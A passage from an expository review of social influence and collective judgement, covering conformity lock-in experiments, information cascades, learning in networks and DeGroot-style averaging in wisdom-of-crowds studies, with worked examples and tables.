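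The researchers predict when people commit by using the tolerance principle, which Charles Yang developed to explain how children learn grammar. It says that a rule covering *N* cases can tolerate up to about *N*/ln *N* exceptions, which is four exceptions for 10 cases and 21 for 100. If people decide this way, a smooth conformity function describes only the average of many individual switches. The experiments can't show whether a group would lock into a worse option, because all the names for a face are equally good.

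### The Music Lab

The Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, made it possible to test whether popularity can keep people choosing a worse option. Participants saw links to 48 songs they did not know, which they could listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. Each of the others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

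The researchers first showed the songs in a grid in random order. They then repeated the experiment with a single list that had the most downloaded songs at the top, so popular songs were also easier to find. Both times, the worlds ended with different rankings of the same songs. Popular songs also got a larger share of the downloads when people could see the counts.

Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and found that the rankings moved closer to the ranking by quality. The table gives the correlation between a song's rank in a world and its rank by quality, averaged over the eight worlds. The last column gives the expected correlation in the later half if people had chosen on quality alone.

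| Version | Earlier half | Later half | Quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

By this measure, the correction was practically complete in the grid version. It was still incomplete in the sorted list, and in one of the eight worlds the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In that world, a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in all the others, though van de Rijt cannot rule out chance. Herding may not have caused all of the early mismatch, because the first participants could try only a few of the 48 songs and often missed the best ones. Later participants could use the counts to decide what to listen to.

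Salganik and Watts ran a harder test in 2008. They let two worlds run for a while and then inverted the rankings. The most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. In 20 of the pairs, the swap put the worse song ahead.

At first, the false counts led people to download the worse songs more often than their quality deserved. But the worse song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs, in both worlds. Among the later participants, even the best song, which had started again from the bottom of the list, got more downloads than its rival, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while the better songs were still catching up, so we don't know where they would have stopped.

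### When a popular mistake corrects itself

Van de Rijt explains these recoveries by arguing that a worse option can keep its majority only if the share of new people choosing it is at least as large as its share so far. If 80% of earlier people chose it, its share will fall unless at least 80% of the next ones do too.

Suppose that 15% of people would choose A over B when judging alone, but that 95% of the first arrivals happen to choose A. If the share of later people choosing A is halfway between that 15% and the overall share so far, 55% of the next group choose A. When that group is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75%, and 45% of the following group choose it. Most newcomers now choose B, but A loses its overall majority only after six such groups have followed the first.

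Van de Rijt reanalyzed earlier experiments, including those in the table, to see whether real responses satisfy the condition. The middle column shows how popular the option appeared to be, and the last column shows how often people then chose it over the alternative.

| Choice | Popularity shown | Then chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Asch's wrong line, with one dissenter | 88% | 9% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar, against untainted wine | 88% | 17% |
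| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures, against fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding projects with four early donations, against none | 100% | 89% |
| Crowdfunding projects with four early donations, against one | 80% | 66% |

Every response is lower than the popularity that prompted it. The rows at or near 100% are a weak test, though, because no response can exceed 100%. In the last section's example with 80% copiers and *α* = 2, support for the worse option would also fall if everyone started out choosing it, but it would settle at 86%. The crowdfunding result of 89% would fit that pattern, but the result of 66% after a popularity of 80% would not, since the same model predicts 83%.

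Van de Rijt therefore ran an experiment long enough to see where the choices settled. In it, 5,068 participants chose between two options on seven questions, on topics such as wallpaper, modern art, election candidates and environmental measures. When people saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, treated here as the worse one. In the main condition, with about 3,500 people, the counts started with false numbers that gave the worse option roughly 93% of the choices. About half of the first hundred participants chose it, somewhat fewer of the next hundred did, and the better option ended with a majority on all seven questions. Averaged over the questions, 39% of participants in this condition chose the worse option, compared with 37% of those who saw no counts.

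### What makes self-correction fail

Van de Rijt later showed, with Gelastopoulos, Analytis and other colleagues, that self-correction is not guaranteed (*The marginal majority effect*, 2024). They point out that many people respond to which option is ahead and care little by how much, so their choices jump when an option passes 50%. Lock-in is possible if this jump is larger than the gap in appeal between the options, which is the difference between the shares of people who would choose each option if both were equally popular.

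A jump can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose the better option has merit *m* = 0.6 and copiers always join the majority, however small. Once the worse option has 51%, all the copiers choose it, as do 40% of the evaluators. Together they keep it above half if copiers make up more than one sixth of the group, compared with two thirds for the smooth curve with *α* = 2. With 20% copiers, the worse option would settle at a narrow but stable majority of 52%.

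Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested their condition on 57 questions from three experiments. The jump was larger than the gap in appeal on 28 questions, and on 27 of these the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run. The less appealing option did so on only 5 of the other 29. These counts probably overstate how often lock-in occurs, because a lead at the end of a run of 100 people might have disappeared in a longer one. On the factual questions, the "less appealing" option was the one that fewer people chose when answering alone, and it could be the correct answer.

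The three experiments had seemed to contradict one another. In one of them, by Macy and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans learned only which party supported a statement more, so a bare majority looked the same as a large one. The party that was less inclined to support the statement ended up supporting it more on 19 of the 20 statements. In van de Rijt's experiment this kind of reversal never happened, but partly because of the questions. Several of them did produce a jump, of up to 23 percentage points, and where the jump was large the options also differed a lot in appeal. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think that lock-in would probably have occurred between more evenly matched options. (They also count a 2008 experiment by Efferson and colleagues, along with Asch's, among those in which influence was too weak to sustain a wrong majority.)

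The jump was especially large for geometry questions, which require expertise, and smaller for matters of taste. Participants had an incentive to get the geometry right. This is further evidence against the idea that people over-respond because they want to fit in, and it suggests that self-correction is least reliable when people are unsure of their own judgment.

Self-correction can also fail because people never see the better option. In another condition of van de Rijt's experiment, participants could choose only an option that one of two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both predecessors had chosen the same option, the computer chose it for the participant. With 93% for the worse option at the start, only about 13 people in 100 had a choice. Under this rule, the worse option becomes more popular whenever more than half of those people choose it, however popular it already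 is. On two of the seven questions, 54% and 55% of the people with a choice chose the worse option, and it locked in.

Van de Rijt expects most real cases of lock-in to come from obstacles of this kind. Shops stock what already sells, and news media cover people who are already famous. In a bank run or a contest between incompatible technologies, an option becomes more attractive because others have chosen it. Where a group punishes dissent, members may have good reason to stay with the majority even when they can see that another option is better.

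## Choosing one after another: information cascades

The copiers in the last two sections follow a majority by habit or temperament, but a group can end up with the worse option even if every member weighs the evidence correctly and cares only about being right. Economists showed this in two 1992 papers, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Banerjee.

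### The model, person by person

In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, people choose between X and Y in a fixed order. At the start, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Each person receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the better option with probability *p*, independently of everyone else's. People see all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and they gain nothing by agreeing with others. Anyone who thinks the options are equally likely to be better chooses by tossing a coin. In the example below, *p* = 0.6 and X is the better option.

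The first person has only a signal to go by, follows it, and is right 60% of the time.

The second person can work out the first person's signal from that person's choice. If the two signals agree, the second person makes the same choice. If the signals disagree, they cancel out and the second person flips the coin. The second person is therefore also right 60% of the time, so seeing the first choice does not improve their accuracy.

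Suppose the first two people both choose X. The third person knows that the first had a signal for X. The second either had one too, or had a signal for Y and chose X on a coin flip. Two choices of X happen with probability 0.48 if X is better and 0.28 if Y is better, so the odds are 12 to 7 in favour of X. If the third person's own signal is for Y, it multiplies those odds by two thirds, to 8 to 7. The odds still favour X, so the third person chooses X whichever signal they have.

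This starts an information cascade, a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores their private evidence and follows the people before them. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen X whatever their own evidence, so learns nothing from that choice. The odds remain 12 to 7 for the fourth person and everyone after.

If the first two choices differ, the signals behind them cancel out. The third person is then in the same position as the first, and the fourth in the same position as the second. Each pair of people therefore starts a correct cascade with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, or leaves matters where they were with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Adding up the chances over all the pairs gives

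$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}\left[1 + p(1-p) + p^2(1-p)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

With *p* = 0.6 this is about 63%. The table shows how quickly the line gets there.

| People so far | Correct cascade | No cascade yet | Wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 5.8% | 34.7% |
| 6 | 62.3% | 1.4% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.1% | 36.8% |
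| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.0% | 36.8% |

In a line of 101 people, the majority is right about 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the independent voters in the jury example. Individual accuracy rises slightly, from 60% to almost 63%, so each person has a reason to look at the earlier choices even though doing so makes the majority less accurate.

Better signals make a correct cascade more likely, but a cascade is only a little more accurate than a single signal. The chance of a correct cascade is 81% when signals are 75% accurate and 94% when they are 90% accurate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), compares this with a line in which people can see all the earlier signals, where the chance of choosing correctly approaches 100% as the line grows. People who see only earlier choices always get less than half of that possible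 improvement over using their own signal alone.

### The evidence that nobody passes on

Banerjee illustrates the problem with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine people have signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so the second person follows the slight initial preference for A and goes there too. Everyone else does the same, although all the signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

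The example is deliberately extreme, since the odd signal would rarely come first in such a lopsided set. But the small head start matters in ordinary cases too. A single choice of A starts a cascade on A, whereas a cascade on B takes two choices of B in a row. If signals are 60% accurate, the line settles on A 79% of the time when A is better, but on B only 47% of the time when B is better.

If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have seen one person choose each restaurant and gone to B, and everyone else would have followed. Banerjee calls the loss that copying imposes on later people a herd externality. The second person has no reason to consider this loss, because revealing their signal would benefit only others.

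Banerjee concludes that people who do not yet know their places in the line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices. In a group of 1,000 people with 60% accurate signals, about 630 choose correctly on average if everyone sees the earlier choices. If the first 101 choose without seeing any, they are right 60% of the time, but the others can follow the majority of those 101 and be right about 98% of the time. This raises the average number of correct choices to about 940.

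Smaller changes also help. In *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin. Each of the first two choices then reveals a signal, and at *p* = 0.6 the chance of a correct cascade rises from 63% to 69%. Mild overconfidence has the same effect, because a person who slightly overrates their own signal follows it when the evidence is balanced.

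The group does worse when the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first person's signal is 61% accurate and everyone else's is 60% accurate, the second person and all the others defer to the first. The group is then right 61% of the time instead of 63%. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts still do, including those of the US Navy. That order lets junior judges give their opinions before there is a senior opinion to follow.

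Cascades also depend on how much a choice can reveal. A person who can only accept or reject an investment hides how strong the evidence was, while one who chooses how much to invest shows it. If actions vary smoothly with people's beliefs, every action reveals something about the signal behind it, and no cascade forms. (Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options and still produces cascades, but only one option in it pays anything. A near miss is worth nothing, so nobody has a reason to shade a choice towards their own signal.)

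### Why a little news can break a cascade

After a million people have followed the first two, the odds in the example are still 12 to 7 in favour of X. Suppose a newspaper then publishes a test favouring Y, and such tests are right 54% of the time, less often than any one person's signal. The odds fall to about 10 to 7. A private signal for Y would now bring them just below even, so the next person chooses Y after a signal for Y and X after a signal for X. Choices reveal signals again, and the group gets another chance to find the better option.

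A cascade can also break when people suspect that circumstances have changed. In the example, it is enough for them to think there is a 25% chance that the better option has since been redrawn at random.

This fragility distinguishes a cascade from the lock-in of the earlier models, where a larger majority is harder to dislodge. Everyone knows that the followers in a cascade add no evidence, so new public information can greatly improve the group's chance of choosing correctly even after a cascade has begun. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are 75% accurate, with occasional public signals of the same accuracy. The chance of ending in a correct cascade rises from 81% without public signals to 86% with one on average, and to 98% with ten.

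Public information released before anyone has chosen can do harm. If it is slightly more reliable than a private signal, everyone follows it from the start, and in the example the group is right only a little over 60% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubt that health authorities should always release sketchy findings quickly, such as the early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol.

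This assumes that people realize how little evidence a long run of identical choices provides. Someone who mistakes twenty followers for twenty independent judges will put the odds at thousands to one instead of 12 to 7, and modest new evidence won't change that person's mind. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Through Imitation* that experiments have found people tend to treat related pieces of evidence as independent. Real cascades may therefore be considerably harder to break than cascades among rational people.

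### Evidence of unlimited strength

A cascade starts when the odds implied by earlier choices are too strong for any private signal to overturn. Smith and Sørensen (1996) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that people choosing one after another can settle permanently on the wrong option if and only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be.

Suppose each person's signal is a reading *s* between 0 and 1, and that high readings are more common when X is better. In one version, readings have density 1/2 + *s* if X is better and 3/2 − *s* if Y is better. The strongest possible reading favours X by only 3 to 1, so once the public odds for Y exceed that, nobody will choose X again. In another version, the densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, and a reading of *s* favours X by *s* to 1 − *s*. A reading of 0.99 favours X by 99 to 1, and one of 0.999 by 999 to 1.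 Someone will eventually get a reading strong enough to break a wrong run, however long it has lasted.

In the second version, no one is ever in a cascade, since an extreme reading could always change the person's choice. But from some point on everyone chooses the same option, because contrary readings strong enough to change a choice become so rare that they stop occurring. Some limited signals produce an intermediate case, in which people never quite stop using their own signals but their choices reveal less and less about them. The line can then still keep choosing the wrong option forever.

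It is hard to tell which case applies to a real group because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey, no data could show whether extremely strong signals are very rare or do not exist. In the published version, Smith and Sørensen (2000) also let people want different things, and find another way learning can stop. Choices can stay split between the options forever, while people can no longer learn anything decisive from the history of choices. An observer might easily take that split as a sign that people were thinking for themselves.

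### Who sees whose choices

In the models so far, everyone sees all the earlier choices. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2008), Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues let each person see only some of them. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, people still learn which option is better in almost any reasonable network. The version published in 2011 calls the requirement a minimal "expansion in observations". For any fixed early group, the chance that a newcomer sees only its members has to shrink to zero as the line grows. If everyone reads only the same ten critics, the condition fails, and later readers know no more than earlier ones.

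When signals are limited, learning fails in most networks, but not in all. It can succeed if, for example, a few people scattered along the line see no one else's choices. Their choices are independent evidence, and later people can count them if they know who chose without seeing others. These isolated people must become rarer as the line grows, because each of them is right only as often as a single signal.

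Seeing fewer earlier choices can also change what a run of choices means. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Informative Imitation*, study people who see only the last few choices and cannot tell how long a run has lasted. Each person decides whether to adopt something new whose value is uncertain, and has some chance of knowing its true value. Some people have so little to lose by adopting that they do so in any case, while the others adopt only if they are confident that it is good.

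Suppose that half the people always adopt the new thing, that one person in five knows whether it is good, and that everyone sees the last two choices. If cautious people who don't know whether it is good never copy, two adoptions in a row are 1.44 times as likely when it is good as when it is bad. If they always copy two adoptions in a row, the ratio is 1.6. Copying makes runs of adoptions longer, and a longer run has reached more informed people who would have ended it if the new thing were bad. Copying by uninformed people therefore makes a run more informative. The effect can reverse if people first learn that the new thing exists by seeing someone choose it.

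### How slow learning can be

A line that is certain to find the better option may take extremely long to do so. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, measure progress by the logarithm of the public odds. If people could see one another's signals, this number would grow in proportion to the number of people, *t*. When they see only choices, it always grows more slowly than that. For signals that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* around +1 or −1, depending on which option is better, it grows in the long run like

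$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\log t}$$

Doubling it requires raising the number of people to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. If the signals were visible, increasing the number from 100 to 200 would be enough.

A choice that agrees with a long run of earlier choices reveals little, because everyone expected it. Only a contrary choice would reveal much, and if people's private signals follow a bell curve, signals strong enough to cause one soon become very rare as the run grows. Everyone chooses correctly from some point on, but the expected time until that point is infinite. If very strong signals are less rare, the expected time can be finite.

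Another measure is the expected total number of people who choose wrongly. It is finite only if strong signals are common enough, and with the readings whose densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s*, they are slightly too rare. A line of people with these readings is certain to settle on the better option eventually, but the expected number of wrong choices is infinite.

*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) examines whether a planner could fix this by controlling what people see of earlier choices and subsidizing one of the options. For a broad class of signals with unlimited strength, no such policy works on a finite budget. Precise information about earlier choices keeps people from making mistakes, but it also leads them to ignore their own signals, so the planner learns little from what they do. With vaguer information, people rely more on their own signals and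 the planner learns more, but they also make more mistakes.

A subsidy for going against the majority would make people use their own signals more, but it has to grow as the evidence for the majority's choice gets stronger. The planner must therefore be able to offer unlimited sums, although the amount paid can be as small as the planner likes because hardly anyone takes up the offers. The subsidies are needed because of people's incentives, and a planner who could tell everyone how much weight to give their own signal would not need them.

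### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced the first cascades in a laboratory in 1997. In their experiment, one urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. Participants took turns drawing a ball from an urn chosen at random, looking at it in private and announcing which urn they thought it was. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 runs, and some of them were wrong.

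Later experiments showed that people join cascades less readily than the theory predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from many of these experiments and found that participants followed their own signals too often to maximize their earnings, given how the people before them had actually behaved. They lost money when their own signal was wrong and they could have learned this from the earlier choices. According to Agranov and colleagues, a 2013 reanalysis with more data and a modified method found a weaker form of this tendency. A 2022 study found it only when a person's own signal conflicted with the earlier choices.

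The 63% in the worked example is too pessimistic for people who overrate their own evidence a little, because this stubbornness reveals their signals to everyone who comes later. It would be too optimistic for people who misread what others' choices are based on, as Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker showed in a 2018 experiment. Four people at a time chose after seeing the choices of earlier groups of four. Each group had already taken the previous ones into account, so a careful participant would have had to subtract some of the earlier choices to avoid counting them twice. Participants rarely did, and on average they would have done better by ignoring everyone else.

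Agranov and colleagues found a case in which copying helped. Groups of eight had 20 rounds to guess whether an urn was mostly red or mostly green. In every round, each member saw a new ball, which was 60% likely to match the urn's majority colour. In one version, participants saw all the balls that anyone in the group had drawn, and in another they also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no new information, since everyone could already see the balls, but participants who saw them were right more often. They relied on others mostly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, which suggests that they were using other people's counting.

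Seeing past guesses also helped participants who saw only their own balls. In that case, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, so they made little use of the extra members' evidence. Both results are consistent with the cascade model, because people in a cascade get one signal and make one choice, whereas every member here got new evidence in every round and could change their mind.

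### Animals that choose in turn

Fish at a fork and birds leaving a tree often choose one after another too. Biologists had usually described their choices with response curves like those in the last section and treated the variation as random. Mann (2018), in *Collective decision making by rational individuals*, works out what fully rational animals would do. Each animal gets a noisy private impression of how much better one option is, sees the choices made before its own, and picks the option with the higher expected value. Nothing in its decision is random, but it looks random to a biologist who cannot see the private impression.

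The model predicts that the order of the earlier choices matters, and that the latest one counts most. Suppose that two arms of a maze, A and B, are in fact identical, and that the noise in each impression is as large as the typical difference between options. The second animal then follows the first about 80% of the time. If it goes the other way, it must have had a strong impression against the first animal's choice. A third animal that has seen one choice of A followed by one of B will therefore choose B about 72% of the time, an effect that a biologist will miss by recording only how many animals chose each arm.

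In *Follow the straggler*, Kadak and Miller (2020) tested the prediction on zebrafish. They trained some fish to swim into the left arm of a Y-shaped maze and others into the right, then released four trained fish, about a second apart, in front of an untrained one. This let them create sequences that rarely occur naturally, such as three fish going left and the last one going right. They then compared five models with the choices of untrained fish in 257 trials.

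The best of the five models was a simple rule of copying the last fish with a fixed probability, fitted at about 83%. Mann's rational model came second, and the two models that ignored order did much worse. For most sequences likely to occur, copying the last fish leads to nearly the same choices as the optimal models, with far less computation. The last fish has seen all the others choose, so its choice already reflects theirs.

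The experiment shows which fish an individual copies, but not how well a whole shoal would do. The untrained fish had no experience of the maze and never found food there, so they had no evidence of their own to ignore or reveal. Theory suggests that a group may lose little if its members look only at the one just ahead. Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille showed in 2019 that, under mild conditions, seeing only the last choice instead of every earlier one does not change whether the expected number of mistakes in a line is finite or infinite. Their result assumes that each person also weighs their own evidence.

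## Averaging estimates, and the weight of central members

People in a cascade see only which option others chose. When the answer is a number, such as a distance or a price, people can share more information by giving their estimates, and someone who hears a different estimate can move part of the way towards it. Members make their own estimates first, then partly copy others. Whether the group gains or loses from this copying depends on how much weight each first estimate has in the end.

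### From attention to influence

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple rule for this process. In every round, each member takes a weighted average of the estimates from the round before, including their own. If $T_{ij}$ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*, and each member's weights add up to one, then *i*'s estimate in round *t* is

$$p_i(t) = \sum_{j} T_{ij}\, p_j(t-1)$$

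The weights never change. As long as every member can reach every other, directly or through others, and someone gives some weight to their own estimate, all the estimates move towards a single number. That number is a weighted average of the first estimates. The weight of *j*'s first estimate is *j*'s influence, $s_j$, and it satisfies

$$s_j = \sum_{i} T_{ij}\, s_i$$

Members are therefore influential if influential people pay attention to them.

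Suppose five people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 1,200. One of them is a hub. The other four, A to D, each give half their weight to their own estimate and half to the hub's. The hub gives half to its own estimate and an eighth to each of the others. If the hub's influence is *h* and each of the others has influence *o*, the formula gives *o* = *o*/2 + *h*/8, so *o* is a quarter of *h*. Since the five influences add up to one, the hub has one half and the others have an eighth each.

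| Member | First guess | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| A | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,075 | 1,100 |
| B | 1,180 | 1,090 | 1,095 | 1,100 |
| C | 1,220 | 1,110 | 1,105 | 1,100 |
| D | 1,300 | 1,150 | 1,125 | 1,100 |

The plain average of the first guesses is 1,160, which is closer to the truth than the estimate the group ends up with. The hub gives other people's guesses as much weight as the other members do. It has four times the influence of each of them because all four listen to the hub, while the hub divides its attention among four people.

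If the errors in the first guesses are independent and equally large, an average that weights each guess by its member's influence $s_j$ is as reliable as a plain average of guesses from $1/\sum s_j^2$ people. This group of five is therefore only as reliable as 3.2 people. If the hub keeps half the influence in a group of 101, the group is about as reliable as four people, and adding more members hardly helps.

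### When a large crowd gets it right

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, assume that the first estimates are independent and right on average. They prove that a crowd following DeGroot's rule then converges on the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. If one person's influence stays at 10%, a tenth of that person's error remains in the final estimate, however many others take part.

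When attention is always mutual and people weight all their contacts equally, each person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. Only extreme popularity can then give someone too much influence. In a network of a million people with about ten contacts each, someone with a thousand contacts has a hundred times the usual influence, but only one ten-thousandth of the total. The risk depends on how concentrated the links are rather than how many there are.

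One-sided attention is more dangerous. Suppose everyone gives 10% of their weight to the same columnist. If the columnist gives 10% of their own weight to everyone else combined, they end up with half the influence in the group, whatever its size. If they give others only 1%, they end up with 91%. The small weight becomes a large influence because people hear the columnist's view again in every round, both directly and through each other, and never discount what they have already taken into account. The word "naive" in Golub and Jackson's title refers to this failure to discount repeated views.

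The ten critics in the last section did lasting damage because later readers read nobody else. Golub and Jackson point out that when people average one another's estimates, a small group can do such damage just by getting some attention from everyone.

The condition also assumes that everybody starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's rule to groups where only a few people have one at the start. An informed person's influence then depends on how many uninformed people first hear about the topic through them. If an evenly connected network has two informed people and one of them reaches 90% of the others first, that person's estimate gets roughly 90% of the weight. A network that would find the truth if everyone started with an estimate can therefore fail to find it when only a few people do, even if nobody has more contacts than anyone else.

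### Less diversity, but no less accuracy

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see one another's estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the last two. The researchers paid for accuracy, so nobody gained anything by agreeing.

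The students' first estimates were far off on average. Switzerland had registered 198 murders in 2006, and their median guess was 170, but their mean guess was 838. For assaults, the true figure was 9,272, the median guess was 4,000 and the mean was 135,051. Most people guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which a guess ten times too high and a guess ten times too low cancel out.

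When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer working outwards from the middle of the range would have had to include about one more estimate on each side to enclose the true answer than in groups that saw no one else's estimates. The students' confidence still rose relative to that of students who answered alone.

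The error of the group's average fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, despite the experiment's reputation for showing that groups get worse. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the long tail of high estimates, which raised the displayed average above the truth while most students' estimates were below it, so moving towards the average usually helped.

Whether these results count as harm depends on whose error one looks at. For squared errors, the "diversity prediction theorem" that Lorenz and colleagues use gives

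$$\text{group's error} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's mean. In the jar example, the average individual error is 12,160 at first, diversity is 10,560 and the group's error is 1,600. Once everyone says 1,100, diversity is zero and both errors are 10,000. The average member has improved, while the group as a whole has got much worse.

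In Lorenz and colleagues' groups, diversity fell and the group's error stayed about the same, so the average student's error must have fallen. Becker (2018) makes this point in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed it. Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect a moderate improvement in the groups' accuracy.

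### Even networks and networks with a hub

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment, published in 2017, in which they controlled who saw whose answers. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the sweets in a jar. In each of 13 trials, one group of 40 formed a decentralized network, in which everyone had the same number of contacts, and another group of 40 formed a centralized network, in which one randomly chosen person had many more contacts than the rest. Participants answered alone, saw the average of their contacts' answers, and revised twice. Eight more groups of 40 revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

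The table gives the changes between the first and the last answer that Becker reports.

| Measure | Decentralized | Answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | no significant change |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | no significant change |

The improvement in the mean is surprising because DeGroot's rule leaves the group's mean unchanged if everyone in a decentralized network gives the same weight to their own estimate. But people who were more accurate at the start revised their estimates less. This was partly because their estimates were already close to those of their contacts, but a weaker correlation between initial error and size of revision remained when the researchers allowed for that (0.25, down from 0.41).

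Under DeGroot's rule, people who revise less have more influence. If all members have the same number of contacts and divide the weight they don't keep on their own estimate equally among those contacts, a person's influence is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the weight they keep. Keeping 80% instead of 50% makes a person two and a half times as influential. Suppose that the five people with the jar all listen to one another equally, and that B and C, whose estimates were closest, keep 80% while the others keep 50%. The group then settles at 1,175 instead of 1,160. In the experiment, decentralized groups improved more on questions where accurate members revised less than inaccurate ones did. The correlation between this tendency and the change in the group's error was −0.71 over 59 estimation tasks.

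In the centralized networks, the spread of estimates fell by 42%, about as much as in the decentralized ones, but neither the mean nor the median reliably improved. The group moved towards the estimate of the person in the centre. The gap between that person's first estimate and the group's mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the later change in the mean. Whether the group became more accurate depended on whether this pull was towards the truth. Even a central person who is further from the truth than the group's mean can improve it. For example, if the truth is 100 and the mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 pulls the group in the right direction.

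Nobody could have sorted the groups this way in advance without knowing the answers. The central people were also chosen at random, whereas many real groups give the central position to someone they believe is competent. The experiment shows that a hub makes a group depend on one person's judgment, but it doesn't show how good that judgment usually is.

### When a few guesses are wildly wrong

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that whether centralization helps or hurts depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. A modelling paper, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), reached a similar conclusion about social influence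 in general.

In Almaatouq and colleagues' model, *n* people make first estimates $a_1$ to $a_n$, and a randomly chosen person, number 1, is central. The group's final estimate is

$$\omega\, a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

where *ω* is the degree of centralization, from 0 for equal influence to 1 for a dictator. In the jar example, *ω* is 0.375.

Suppose that the truth is 120, nine people guess 100, and the tenth guesses 10,000. With equal influence, the group's estimate is 1,090. With *ω* = 0.5, it is 595 if one of the nine is in the centre and 5,545 if the tenth is. The centralized group is therefore closer to the truth nine times out of ten, because the person with the extreme guess is unlikely to be in the centre. When estimates cluster around the truth without a long tail, giving the central member extra weight only adds that person's error.

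This depends on how one scores the groups. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the centralized group comes closer, and acknowledge that other measures could give different results. In the example, the average miss is 970 in both cases, because the one very large error cancels out the nine improvements. If large errors are especially harmful, the centralized group does worse. If somebody can collect the first guesses, taking their median gives 100, which is better than either.

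Long tails are common, though. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first answers to most of the 32 questions were consistent with a lognormal distribution. This distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has a long right tail on an ordinary one.

To test the model, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments, including those by Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they checked whether a lognormal distribution or a bell curve fitted the first estimates better. The lognormal fitted better for most tasks, and on these, groups that exchanged information made smaller errors than groups that did not. They made larger errors on the tasks where the bell curve fitted better.

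That is good evidence that the first estimates matter, but weaker evidence about hubs. The reanalysis treats every group as decentralized before its members interact and as centralized afterwards, on the grounds that some people are always more persuasive or stubborn than others. Even Becker's evenly connected networks count as centralized by this definition. The reanalysis therefore compares exchanging estimates with not exchanging them. A direct test of the effect of hubs would have to compare groups with and without a hub on the same long-tailed questions.

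### Choosing whom to follow

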